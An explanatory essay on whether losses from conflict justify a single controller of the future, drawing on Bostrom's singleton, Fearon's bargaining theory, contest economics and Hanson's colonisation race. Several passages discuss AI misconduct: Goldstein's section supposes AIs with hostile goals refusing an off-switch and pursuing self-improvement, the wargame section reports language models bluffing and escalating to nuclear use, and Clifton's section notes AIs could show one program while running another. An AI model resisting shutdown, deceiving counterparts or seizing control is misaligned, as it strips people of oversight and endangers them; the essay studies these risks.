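# Do losses from threats and conflict justify putting one actor in control of the future?

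## The argument and the terms it uses

In debates about the long-term future, the case for centralization is the claim that civilisation would do better under one final authority than under several independent powers. The main argument for it is that conflict causes large losses. Powerful actors who want different things may arm against each other, race for territory, extort and fight, and so waste much of what the future could have held. An actor without rivals has nobody to fight, but the future then follows that one actor's values. If those values are bad, or just narrow, nobody else has the power to do better.

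Advanced AI has made the choice more pressing. Stefan Torges of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wrote in November 2026 that unconstrained control over powerful enough AI could give one person or a small group a decisive advantage over everyone else. Several actors might instead get comparable systems at about the same time and coexist indefinitely. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, uses "unipolar" for a future shaped by a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and "multipolar" for one shaped by several, working together or against each other.

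### What counts as a singleton

The standard term for the centralized option, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. The universe could hold many singletons, so long as they were too far apart to affect one another.

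The definition of a singleton does not require a ruler. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. Bostrom even counts a moral code, if it spreads to everyone and is detailed enough to coordinate the whole society, although no person or office would be in charge. Such a code could spread if it told its followers to favour one another and they could detect cheats, because once enough people had joined, outsiders would do better by joining too. A singleton can also contain many independent agents who pursue their own goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do, and those agents or their representatives may decide what the singleton does.

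So "centralized" does not by itself mean "ruled by one actor's values". A *single controller* is a narrower term for a singleton in which one person, a small group or an AI sets the aims. A *multipolar future* is one in which several independent actors with different values hold lasting power. A democratic world republic is neither. The argument from conflict is for a single controller, so its proponents have to show why a democratic world republic would not do just as well.

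### What centralization might gain and what it might cost

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that a world of many top-level powers perhaps could not. The first he lists is arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. The second is a race to colonise space, which, in a model by the economist Robin Hanson, would use up the resources that the colonists were racing for. Bostrom also lists extreme inequality, in which one state, group or individual gets a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take most of what there is. This problem fits awkwardly in a case for a single controller because, as Bostrom concedes, the grab might itself produce a singleton. The advantage belongs to a singleton that people set up beforehand, on fairer terms.

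The remaining item is unwanted evolution. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a society of uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. Uploads can outsource parts of their thinking to specialist modules, starting with arithmetic and language and ending with decisions about their own lives. Those who outsource more are more productive and can make more copies of themselves. Keeping a whole mind becomes a pleasant habit, like growing one's own vegetables, and loses out over time. The result could be a very wealthy and complex economy with no conscious beings to benefit from it. Bostrom does not predict this outcome. He claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that competition will keep favouring the things people care about.

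One remedy is to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind worth having. A single country cannot do this for long, because the tax makes it less productive than rivals without one, and competition among countries then selects against it. Only an agency with no outside competitors can sustain the policy.

The argument from conflict appears in the same paper. Bostrom considers a general war over resources, which brings spending on arms and security, casualties and missed chances to collaborate. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently and verifiably to an alliance, so the war could end with a winning coalition whose members can never turn on each other. That coalition would be a kind of singleton. Creating a singleton at the start could therefore lead to the same outcome while "avoiding the wastage and attrition". The case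 for a single controller recognisably descends from this argument, with the large difference that Bostrom's survivors form an alliance.

The opposing risk is that a singleton turns out bad. In a world of many states, competitors can overtake or invade a country that ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, foreign technology can reach it, and its reformers can point to a happier society next door. A bad singleton would have no outside societies to limit the damage in these ways. Bostrom writes that "all the eggs are in one basket", and adds that a good singleton might reduce the hazard by keeping up a variety of societies within itself, but this safeguard depends on the singleton being good. With enough surveillance and control over minds, an oppressive global regime could also become permanent.

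The same worry is more serious when the controller is an AI. Alignment is the task of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intended, and *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that with only one such AI, alignment has to succeed on the only attempt.

Bostrom also warned that some singletons would be bureaucratic and inefficient, and that trying to create one by force, against opponents with real power, could be very destructive. He still thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some sort, though he was forecasting this rather than recommending it.

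### A unit for comparing futures

Weighing conflict against narrow values requires a common scale, and Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) offers one. It assigns 1 to the best feasible future, meaning how things would turn out at the 99.99th percentile of what could happen, and 0 to near-term extinction. Values in between are defined by gambles, so a future is worth 0.4 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 60 per cent chance of extinction. *Attainable value* is the value of the best future that could realistically be reached, so it equals 1 on this scale. The essay calls a future "near-best" if its value is at least 0.9 and "mostly-great" if it is at least 0.5. A future can also have a value below 0 if it contains enough that is bad.

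A future that most people would call a triumph can score close to zero on this scale. An example is a future in which a hundred billion people, free and very happy, live on an unspoiled Earth and wherever else they like. On moral views that count every flourishing life equally, a civilisation spread across galaxies could be billions of times better. Many reasonable moral views, though not all, allow this kind of calculation, including some that do not judge acts by their results alone.

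*Conflict loss* is the value lost because actors arm, race, fight or carry out threats, compared with a deal they could have made instead. If two powers divide the galaxy peacefully and one fills its half with things the other thinks pointless, the second may regret it bitterly, but there is no conflict loss. The two powers disagree about what is valuable, and that problem has a different kind of remedy.

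### Moral trade

The remedy is *moral trade*, an exchange between parties with different moral views that makes the world better by each party's view. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake and gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and thinks that animals do not matter morally, though he likes many vegetarian dishes. Without either changing the other's mind, they agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will start giving 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in return for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

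Ord says the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to the diet and that he would not have given up meat anyway, which is much harder to check.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the idea to the whole future. If most people want a pleasant human civilisation and a minority want as much wellbeing as the universe can hold, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each side would get nearly everything it hoped for. Superintelligent advisers might also draw up unbreakable contracts, which would solve at least part of the trust problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if a mostly-great future is a narrow target that people would otherwise miss, this sort of compromise is the most likely route to a very good future.

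Having more people in power can also make it easier to fund moral public goods. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses these goods, which many people want for moral reasons but want less than their own private projects. An end to distant poverty is one example. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a condition for a deal to fund them. If each person values a unit of spending on the shared good at a fraction *m* of a unit spent on a private project, then *N* people who each contribute one unit lose 1 apiece and gain *mN*. The deal leaves everyone better off only when *N* is greater than 1/*m*. At *m* = 1/1,000, a thousand powerful people would break even, and two thousand would each gain 2 for the 1 they gave up. A lone ruler with the same tastes would spend everything on the private project.

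MacAskill and Moorhouse treat concentrated power as an obstacle because a small group of powerholders is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view, and someone without resources has nothing to trade. They also regard threats as an obstacle, since actors who can bargain can also extort, and on many moral views even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good. Spreading power more widely makes it more likely that some powerholder has the correct moral view, but also that some powerholder is willing to make threats.

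In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of the essay, MacAskill guesses that, given survival, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of that of the best future, leaving aside futures dominated by suffering. If that is even roughly right, most attainable value is still at stake.

### The five premises

The case for a single controller needs five claims:

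1. Independent actors with different values will suffer large conflict losses.
2. They cannot prevent these losses themselves.
3. A single controller would avoid them.
4. Getting to a single controller costs less than it saves.
5. The saving exceeds the value that the future loses by following narrower values.

If all five hold, a single controller is better than a multipolar future. Each of them could be false.

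Conflict losses might be small. Fighting destroys things that both sides could have shared, so actors who can judge each other's strength and trust each other's promises have a reason to settle. Attacking might also take so many more resources than defending that few actors try it.

The losses might also be large by default but preventable. Independent actors could adopt policies that make threats pointless, or set up joint enforcement that binds them all. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a democratic one. If rival powers can build that together, they can coordinate without letting any one of them choose the aims, and the case for a single controller becomes a case for good institutions. A defender of single control therefore has to explain why actors strong enough to wreck the future can't agree on a way to avoid doing so.

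The third premise, that a single controller would bring peace, is false if enough conflict survives inside the new order or at its borders. A singleton can by definition defeat every challenge to its supremacy, but a real controller might not be able to. It might face plots, quarrels over succession, subordinates with aims of their own, or rivals beyond its reach.

The transition to control by one actor may also be the most harmful part. Actors who see that someone is about to gain permanent control over them have a strong reason to fight while they still can. Any estimate of the transition's harm has to include failed attempts to take control as well as the successful one. If an attempt starts the war it was supposed to prevent, the fourth premise fails.

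The last premise depends on whose values win and on how much variety is worth. It is false if moral trade among many actors would have added more than their conflicts destroyed. It would be easy to defend if everyone, given time and good advice, came to hold the same correct moral view and wanted to act on it, because a dictator would then do about as well as anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of their early readers believed something like this. They reject it because if there is a moral truth, it may well strike people as alien and leave them unmoved, and if there is none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same view.

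## Why actors who could make a deal still fight

The first premise, that independent actors will suffer large losses from conflict, raises an old puzzle. War destroys things, so however a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree to the same outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, turned this puzzle into a simple bargaining model, and writers on conflict between AIs have built on it.

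Many familiar explanations of war do not show why the two sides failed to find a settlement that both preferred. Among them are the facts that no world government stops states from fighting and that a state may expect to gain more from a war than it will lose.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any split that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any split that gives it more than 30. Both do better than war if A gets between 50 and 70 and B gets the rest.

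In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and A and its opponent would lose *a* and *b* by fighting, then both sides prefer a deal to war when it gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is their combined loss from war, which is 20 in the example. When that loss is small, the range is narrow and small misjudgements can leave no deal that both sides would accept, but the war also wastes little of the prize. This is somewhat reassuring if the prize is most of the reachable universe, but the model includes only the fighters' losses, and a war could destroy a great deal that matters to others.

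The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that the prize can be divided finely, and that neither side would rather toss a coin for the whole prize than take half. It also assumes that each side acts as a unit, but rulers often keep the gains of a war and leave the costs to soldiers and taxpayers. If neither ruler bears any of the costs, the range in the example shrinks to a single point, at 60. Fearon thought this problem very important in practice but set it aside to ask why even leaders who consider all the costs might fight.

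### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent and B puts its own at 70 per cent. A now holds out for at least 50 and B for at least 60, so no split of 100 satisfies both. Fearon argues that fully rational actors with the same information would reach the same estimate, so they must disagree because one side knows something the other does not. If they pooled what they knew, there would again be splits that both prefer to fighting.

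Some secrets lose their value once they are revealed. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

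Actors also bluff, because they want a good deal as well as a peaceful one. Suppose both sides again agree that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100, and A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A knows that war would cost B 10, it demands just under 70 and B accepts. But suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that war would cost B 10 and a 60 per cent chance that it would cost B 30, in which case B would let A have almost 90. If A demands about 90, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting it and a 40 per cent chance of a war worth 50 to A. The average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, which is better than a safe 70. So A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40 per cent risk of a war that leaves both sides worse off. A can't learn B's cost by asking, because B would claim to be ready to fight in either case.

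In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A warning is credible only if the government backs it with steps a bluffer would not take, such as mobilising troops and staking its reputation on the threat, but those steps can themselves cause the war.

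### Deals that will not hold

Two sides with no secrets from each other may still fight if one can't trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 in each of two rounds, and a war in the first round settles both. Each side loses 10 if they fight. A's chance of winning is 60 per cent now but will fall to 10 per cent before the second round. If they fight now, A can expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 and B can expect 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 120 and B 80 over the two rounds. But B can hand over at most 100 in the first round, so A would have to wait until the second for the other 20. By then A could expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting, so B would have no reason to hand over anything. A foresees this and attacks in the first round, because it expects more from war (110) than the 100 it could get from a deal.

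Fearon's own version has endless rounds and a single shift in power after the first. The declining side attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)². Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining side's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much both sides value the next round relative to the present one. In this model patience makes war more likely. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards 0 and even a small shift in power is enough to cause war, because concessions in the first round cannot make up for being weaker in every later round.

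The declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. A rising power can sometimes keep the peace by giving up part of its new strength, and Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" for territorial gains this way. This is harder when what is in dispute is itself a source of power. Powell (2006) gives the example of the Golan Heights in 1967, where any concession would have changed the two sides' strength in later bargaining.

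A large advantage to whoever strikes first also makes deals fragile. If A wins 75 per cent of the time when it attacks first and 45 per cent when B does, A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 45. These demands again add up to more than 100. Fearon doubts that this has caused many wars by itself. He notes that European leaders in 1914 apparently had extreme views about the value of striking first, yet had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of deals that will hold and makes every other problem worse.

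Some prizes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian war, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. Fearon finds indivisibility a weak explanation for war, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. A draw that gives A a 60 per cent chance of the throne is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more than each expects from war. Powell goes further and argues that even an indivisible prize leaves a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. However, each side still has to trust the other to keep the deal. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton imagines two countries that draw lots for a holy site, and notes that the loser has no reason to give up the site unless something binds it to the result.

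### Clashing demands and a taste for conflict

Clifton's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, is about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AIs with broad abilities at or above the human level. It lists the ways rational agents can end up with an outcome that all of them would exchange for another. These include private information, the inability to commit, an indivisible prize when the agents cannot draw lots, and miscoordination, which is Clifton's main addition. The list is meant to be complete apart from a few implausible cases.

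Miscoordination can prevent a deal even when both sides know the odds and can make any binding commitment. Suppose A commits itself to accept no less than 65, while B, without knowing this, commits itself to accept no less than 45. Either commitment alone would have led to a peaceful split that both prefer to war. Together the demands total 110, which is more than there is to divide, so the two sides fight. Each commitment may have been a reasonable risk, given what each side knew about the other. A commitment race, in which both sides hurry to bind themselves first, makes such clashes more likely.

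Clifton treats preferences for conflict separately. A spiteful agent wants its rival to do badly, and an unforgiving one would rather punish a rival indefinitely than settle for less than it asked. Clifton thinks the pure forms are unlikely, but milder forms still do harm because they make war seem less bad, which leaves fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting. AIs might acquire these preferences in training, for instance if developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, since a system can improve its ranking by hurting the others. If one side truly prefers fighting to any settlement, the two sides haven't missed a deal, so strictly there is no conflict loss, though everyone else may lose a lot.

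### What greater intelligence could fix

Optimists expect superintelligent actors to stop fighting wars. Two of them could predict how a war would go, perhaps by simulating it many times, and divide the prize accordingly. If A won 60 per cent of the simulated wars, A and B would split the prize 60 to 40 and save the 20 that a real war would have destroyed. They could also stage a contest over 1 per cent of their territory and bind themselves to the result, or merge into one agent that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals.

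AIs might well have tools for this that states lack. Clifton suggests that two AIs could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other's workings. The copies would report only what the AIs needed to reach a bargain, so neither AI would have to reveal its weak points. To make a treaty binding, the AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry it out. If both tools worked perfectly, private information, shifting power and indivisible prizes would no longer be reasons to fight.

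Miscoordination would remain a problem even then. A and B could learn from a perfect simulation that any split between 50 and 70 beats war, but A would still prefer 70 and B would prefer 50, and each can gain by committing early to a hard demand. Clifton notes that better tools for commitment do not remove this problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They could reduce the damage with fallback rules, such as a promise to try a second bargaining procedure if their first demands are incompatible. Greater intelligence also does not stop a spiteful agent from wanting conflict.

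These tools may also fail. An actor can show its rival one program and run another. If A has a secret weapon, B can promise A a larger share in return for proof, but just learning that the weapon exists may help B prepare. Clifton adds that a vast civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that others could learn it only through simulations that need a lot of computing power. Partial progress on these tools could even backfire, because actors whose commitments are more credible may be more willing to make threats.

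Timing may be the most serious problem. AIs could become able to start a devastating war well before they can redesign themselves or build a successor to enforce a treaty. An AI that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals. Optimism is therefore more reasonable about mature civilisations that already have these tools than about the years before the tools exist.

### War between AI and humanity

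Humans and AIs may have to bargain during those years. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AIs that have goals in conflict with humanity's, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. It leaves out vastly stronger AIs because they would have no reason to bargain with humans.

Humans and AIs would find it hard to judge each other's strength. They would have no earlier wars to learn from, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of victory from a benchmark score. Some weapons that kill people would not affect software. Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone does not cause war, since two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds. The argument therefore depends on reasons for them to disagree. AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, humans may be overconfident because they think of AIs as docile tools, and both sides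 may bluff.

Power would also keep shifting, perhaps in sudden jumps, as developers trained larger systems and AIs helped improve themselves. Humans would then be in A's position in the two-round example, bargaining with a party they expect to be much stronger later. Some of the most likely disputes would be about power itself. If humans want an off-switch and the AIs do not, any concession by the AIs would weaken them in every later negotiation. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement would shift some power toward the AIs.

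Goldstein's third worry is escalation. Human enemies have often kept wars limited by respecting obvious lines, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back only if it expects the other to do the same, and shared lines create that expectation. AIs may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return for AIs sparing human ones, and their data centres may even stand inside human cities.

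The proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast they grow, a territory for AIs (Antarctica is one suggestion) and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. None of them requires a single controller. Goldstein gives good reasons to think that war between humans and AIs would be harder to avoid than war between states, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a war is. Much of his case depends on how different humans and AIs are. Two AIs of similar design might understand each other far better, though shifts in power could still bring them into conflict.

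### Wargames with language models

Several researchers have tested how today's AI systems behave in conflicts by giving language models roles in wargames. An early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) used invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

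A more elaborate experiment followed in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action, then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

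At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale. No player ever picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing. They also bluffed, and their actions matched their announcements only about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a time limit.

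These results look like the problems Fearon describes, but the design of the games explains part of them. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The games had victory conditions and every one produced a winner, so a player had little to gain by settling for a share. In the games about a rising power, the models reasoned that they had to act before their chance was gone, but at least some of them had read in their instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

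Small changes in wording can also greatly change the outcome. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs in every language and scenario.

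Jensen and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from some of the same models. They collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 scenarios, each in many variants. Every model, including GPT-5.2, chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent. Touchent described a game in the prompt, told the adviser that its leaders expected to win and never mentioned civilians, while Jensen and colleagues used scenarios that experts in international relations had based partly on research into real crises. Answers also varied when the wording was identical, and all five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

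These experiments are weak evidence about how powerful AIs would treat one another. They show that current models can bluff and escalate when a game encourages it, but they don't test the optimistic view, because none of them let the players inspect each other's code or sign a binding treaty. Jensen and colleagues ran one small check in which models could reject the listed options and write their own. On arms control, the models wrote their own option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had not included.

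## Waste without fighting in arms races and races for territory

Rivals who never fight can still waste much of what they are competing for. When A and B divide a prize peacefully, the split depends on how well each would do in a war, so each can get a better deal by arming before the talks begin. A settlement spares them the damage of a war but doesn't recover what they spent on weapons.

### How much rivals spend

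Economists call this kind of competition a contest, and the standard model comes from Gordon Tullock. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the model and its variants. In the simplest version, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets their spending back. If A spends 30 and B spends 10, A has a 75 per cent chance of winning.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and each has spent 10 so far. If A spends 1 more, its chance rises from 50 per cent to 11/21, or about 52.4 per cent. That adds 2.4 to A's expected winnings, so A spends it, and B has the same reason to spend more. They stop when each has spent 25, because one more unit would then raise A's chance only to 26/51, which adds slightly less than 1. Together they have spent 50, and each still has an even chance of winning, as it would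 if neither had spent anything.

The same reasoning works for any number of equal rivals. Suppose one of them spends *x* on a prize worth *V* while the others spend *Y* in total. Its expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. Extra spending raises its expected winnings at a rate of *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)², and the rival stops adding more when this rate falls to 1, the cost of a unit. Since all *n* rivals are alike, *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, which gives *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Total spending is therefore *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Two rivals together use up half the value of the prize, and ten use up 90 per cent of it, with each spending 9 per cent of its value to win 10 per cent on average.

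The rivals would all gain from a pact to spend nothing, but if everyone else kept to it, one rival could win the whole prize with a tiny outlay. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, point out that rivals with no authority above them have to enforce their own agreements by threatening force, which requires arms. If people could commit in advance to a way of sharing the prize, the least wasteful arrangement would be a single group that included everyone. However, they find that this is generally no longer true once managing disputes inside the group takes resources.

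### When rivals waste less

The result holds even if the winner doesn't take everything, because rivals who are neutral about risk spend just as much when they divide the prize in proportion to their arms. The result depends more on other assumptions.

One assumption behind the waste of 50 on a prize of 100 is that the rivals are equal. If arms cost B four times as much as they cost A, Corchón's formulas imply that each side spends 16, so the total waste falls to 32, and A wins 80 per cent of the time. With three or more rivals, the weakest may not compete at all.

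Secure holdings reduce the waste further. Suppose A already holds the prize, and its defences are so strong that it would win 90 per cent of the time if both sides spent the same amount. Each then spends only 9. If instead B has no way to take 90 of the 100, the two compete for the remaining 10 and waste 5 between them. The formula therefore gives the loss as a share of what rivals can still take from one another, which may be a small part of what they own.

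Spending that has other uses may not reduce the waste, because rivals can respond by spending more. Suppose half of every unit spent comes back as a bigger prize, as when armies build roads that the winner will use. Each unit spent then loses only half a unit, so in Corchón's model A and B spend 100 instead of 50, and their net loss is still 50. If the benefits go to outsiders instead, the loss shrinks, because the rivals have no reason to spend more.

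The evidence for the model is mixed. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022) note in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* that people outside the laboratory often spend very little competing for very valuable prizes, for instance in lobbying. In experiments, where the prizes are small, participants have spent more than the prize was worth. Dickson and colleagues show that both patterns can arise if rivals value each additional gain less than the one before. For example, if the value of a share grows with the square root of its size, a prize a hundred times larger attracts only ten times as much spending, so the wasted fraction falls to a tenth of what it was.

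How hard actors compete for galaxies could depend heavily on what they want them for. Someone who wants a pleasant life for a few billion people has little use for a second galaxy and would not give up much to win one. Someone who wants as many happy people or monuments as possible would value the second galaxy as much as the first and compete just as hard for it.

### Military spending today

Military spending is a rough measure of this loss today. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), put the world total for 2025 at $2,887 billion, or $352 per person. That was 2.5 per cent of world output, up from 2.2 per cent in 2016. China spent an estimated 1.7 per cent of its output and the United States 3.1 per cent. Russia spent about 7.5 per cent and Ukraine about 40 per cent, but they were at war with each other, so their budgets also include the cost of fighting.

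The total overstates the waste in one respect, since even a world government would need some armed forces. But it also leaves out intelligence work, the long-term care of veterans and nominally civilian research that is really military, all of which Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) mention in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*. They compare the costs of conflict with the efficiency lost through taxation and trade barriers, which economists study much more. Estimates of that loss run from 0.5 to about 2.5 per cent of output for taxation and from 0.01 to 0.2 per cent for trade barriers. Military budgets alone match the highest of these estimates.

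Even so, 2.5 per cent is far below what the simplest models imply. In a model described by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two equal sides divide their resources between weapons and useful production, and the winner takes everything both sides produce. Each side puts half its resources into weapons, twenty times the real share. The most likely explanation for the gap is that countries today can't easily take most of what other countries own.

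If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation that spent 2.5 per cent of its resources on arms forever would lose about 2.5 per cent of the value it could attain. That is a small loss to accept for keeping many independent powers, but this estimate leaves out the chance that they will one day use the weapons.

Some military spending also produces things that people want, such as the internet and computers, which have roots in military research. Skaperdas and Vaidya ask why a government should fund weapons in the hope of useful by-products when it could fund civilian research directly. That is a fair objection, but governments might not pay for the research without a rival to fear.

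Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, accepts that arms races generally speed up innovation, and that this is good when the innovation is beneficial and safe. Competition between companies likewise hurts the companies and helps their customers. Tomasik thinks general AI is an exception, because racing developers may skimp on safety to improve their odds of winning. If so, the main harm from an AI race is the added risk of disaster, which doesn't show up in budgets. Rival teams would also keep discoveries about controlling AI to themselves. But they would be just as secretive about how to make AI more powerful, which would slow progress on that too, and Tomasik is unsure which effect is larger.

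### Hanson's race to the stars

Stars beyond the solar system have no owners, so no one's claim to them is secure. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models how independent colonies would spread among them. A small colony ship, called a seed, lands at a star. The colony grows using the resources there, builds more seeds and launches them at other stars. The first to land at an empty star keeps it.

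Some colonists might be savers, who keep most of a star's resources for long and comfortable lives, while others might be sprinters, who turn everything into new seeds and launch them as soon as it is worthwhile. The sprinters would reach the next stars first, and the savers' ships would find those stars occupied. After enough generations, nearly everyone at the frontier would descend from sprinters, even if sprinters were rare at the start. In another essay, *The Great Filter*, Hanson writes that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce end up outnumbered.

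This outcome can occur even if nobody wants it. Rivals in Tullock's contest choose to spend, and an agreement they trusted could persuade them to spend less, but in Hanson's race, colonists who prefer not to compete have no descendants at the frontier.

In the model, the burning continues until each colony at the frontier founds only one successor on average. If each founded two, colonists could launch earlier with fewer seeds, or send their seeds farther, and pull ahead of everyone else without dying out. So if a star's resources yield a million seeds, on average all but one fail on the way, through breakdowns or collisions with dust and cosmic rays. Hardier seeds would therefore be very valuable. If the risk per light year is constant, a million seeds that are twice as hardy are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

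Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonies are free to choose their own strategies, and that their values differ or can change. The expansion must also last long enough for selection to work. The race could begin even under a single controller if the colonies became independent and their values drifted apart.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth. They may leave the mass of the stars, the clouds of gas and dust, and most starlight unused, because large engineering projects take too long to produce benefits. They also miss some stars entirely. Few colonists stay behind, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up with the frontier. Hanson wrote partly to explain how such a wave of colonists could have passed Earth long ago and left the quiet sky that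 astronomers see.

Much could therefore survive the race. Slower colonists with different values might arrive later and make good use of what is left, and Hanson says the model's most serious gap may be that it ignores these slower waves. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the volume the first had reached, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. Hanson does not estimate how much value the race would destroy. Bostrom's summary, that the race would use up what the colonists were racing for, goes further than the model.

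### Why the race might not happen

Selection needs many generations, and settlers might not go through many. Hanson's colonists advance in fairly short hops. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with a model of long-range settlement in which settlers go through few generations and use limited resources. Fewer generations would give sprinters less time to take over. But the paper cautions that the long-range model does not aim for the greatest possible speed, and that competition among the settlers might push them towards other strategies.

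The speed of light also limits how much time extra energy can save. A ship that covers 1,000 light years at 90 per cent of the speed of light takes 1,111 years. At 99 per cent it takes 1,010 years, and each kilogram needs nearly five times as much energy. At 99.9 per cent it takes 1,001 years, for another three and a half times the energy. When the first to land gets everything, those last nine years can decide who owns a star, so the rising energy requirement does not end the race by itself. A head start does more to end it. If a ship at 99 per cent of light speed leaves 11 years before its rivals, none of them can overtake it on this journey. This gives everyone a strong reason to launch first, but leaves the rivals no reason to waste energy on a chase once they are that far behind.

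If colonists agreed on who owns each star before any ship left, nobody would gain by reaching someone else's star first, provided the owner could evict squatters or make them pay. Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce claims to empty stars, since the leading ships travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. That speed is a good reason to doubt that anyone could police ships already in flight, but if all the colonists start from one solar system, they can settle their claims and inspect one another's ships before launch. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". A single controller could impose a division of the stars, or several powers could agree on one by treaty.

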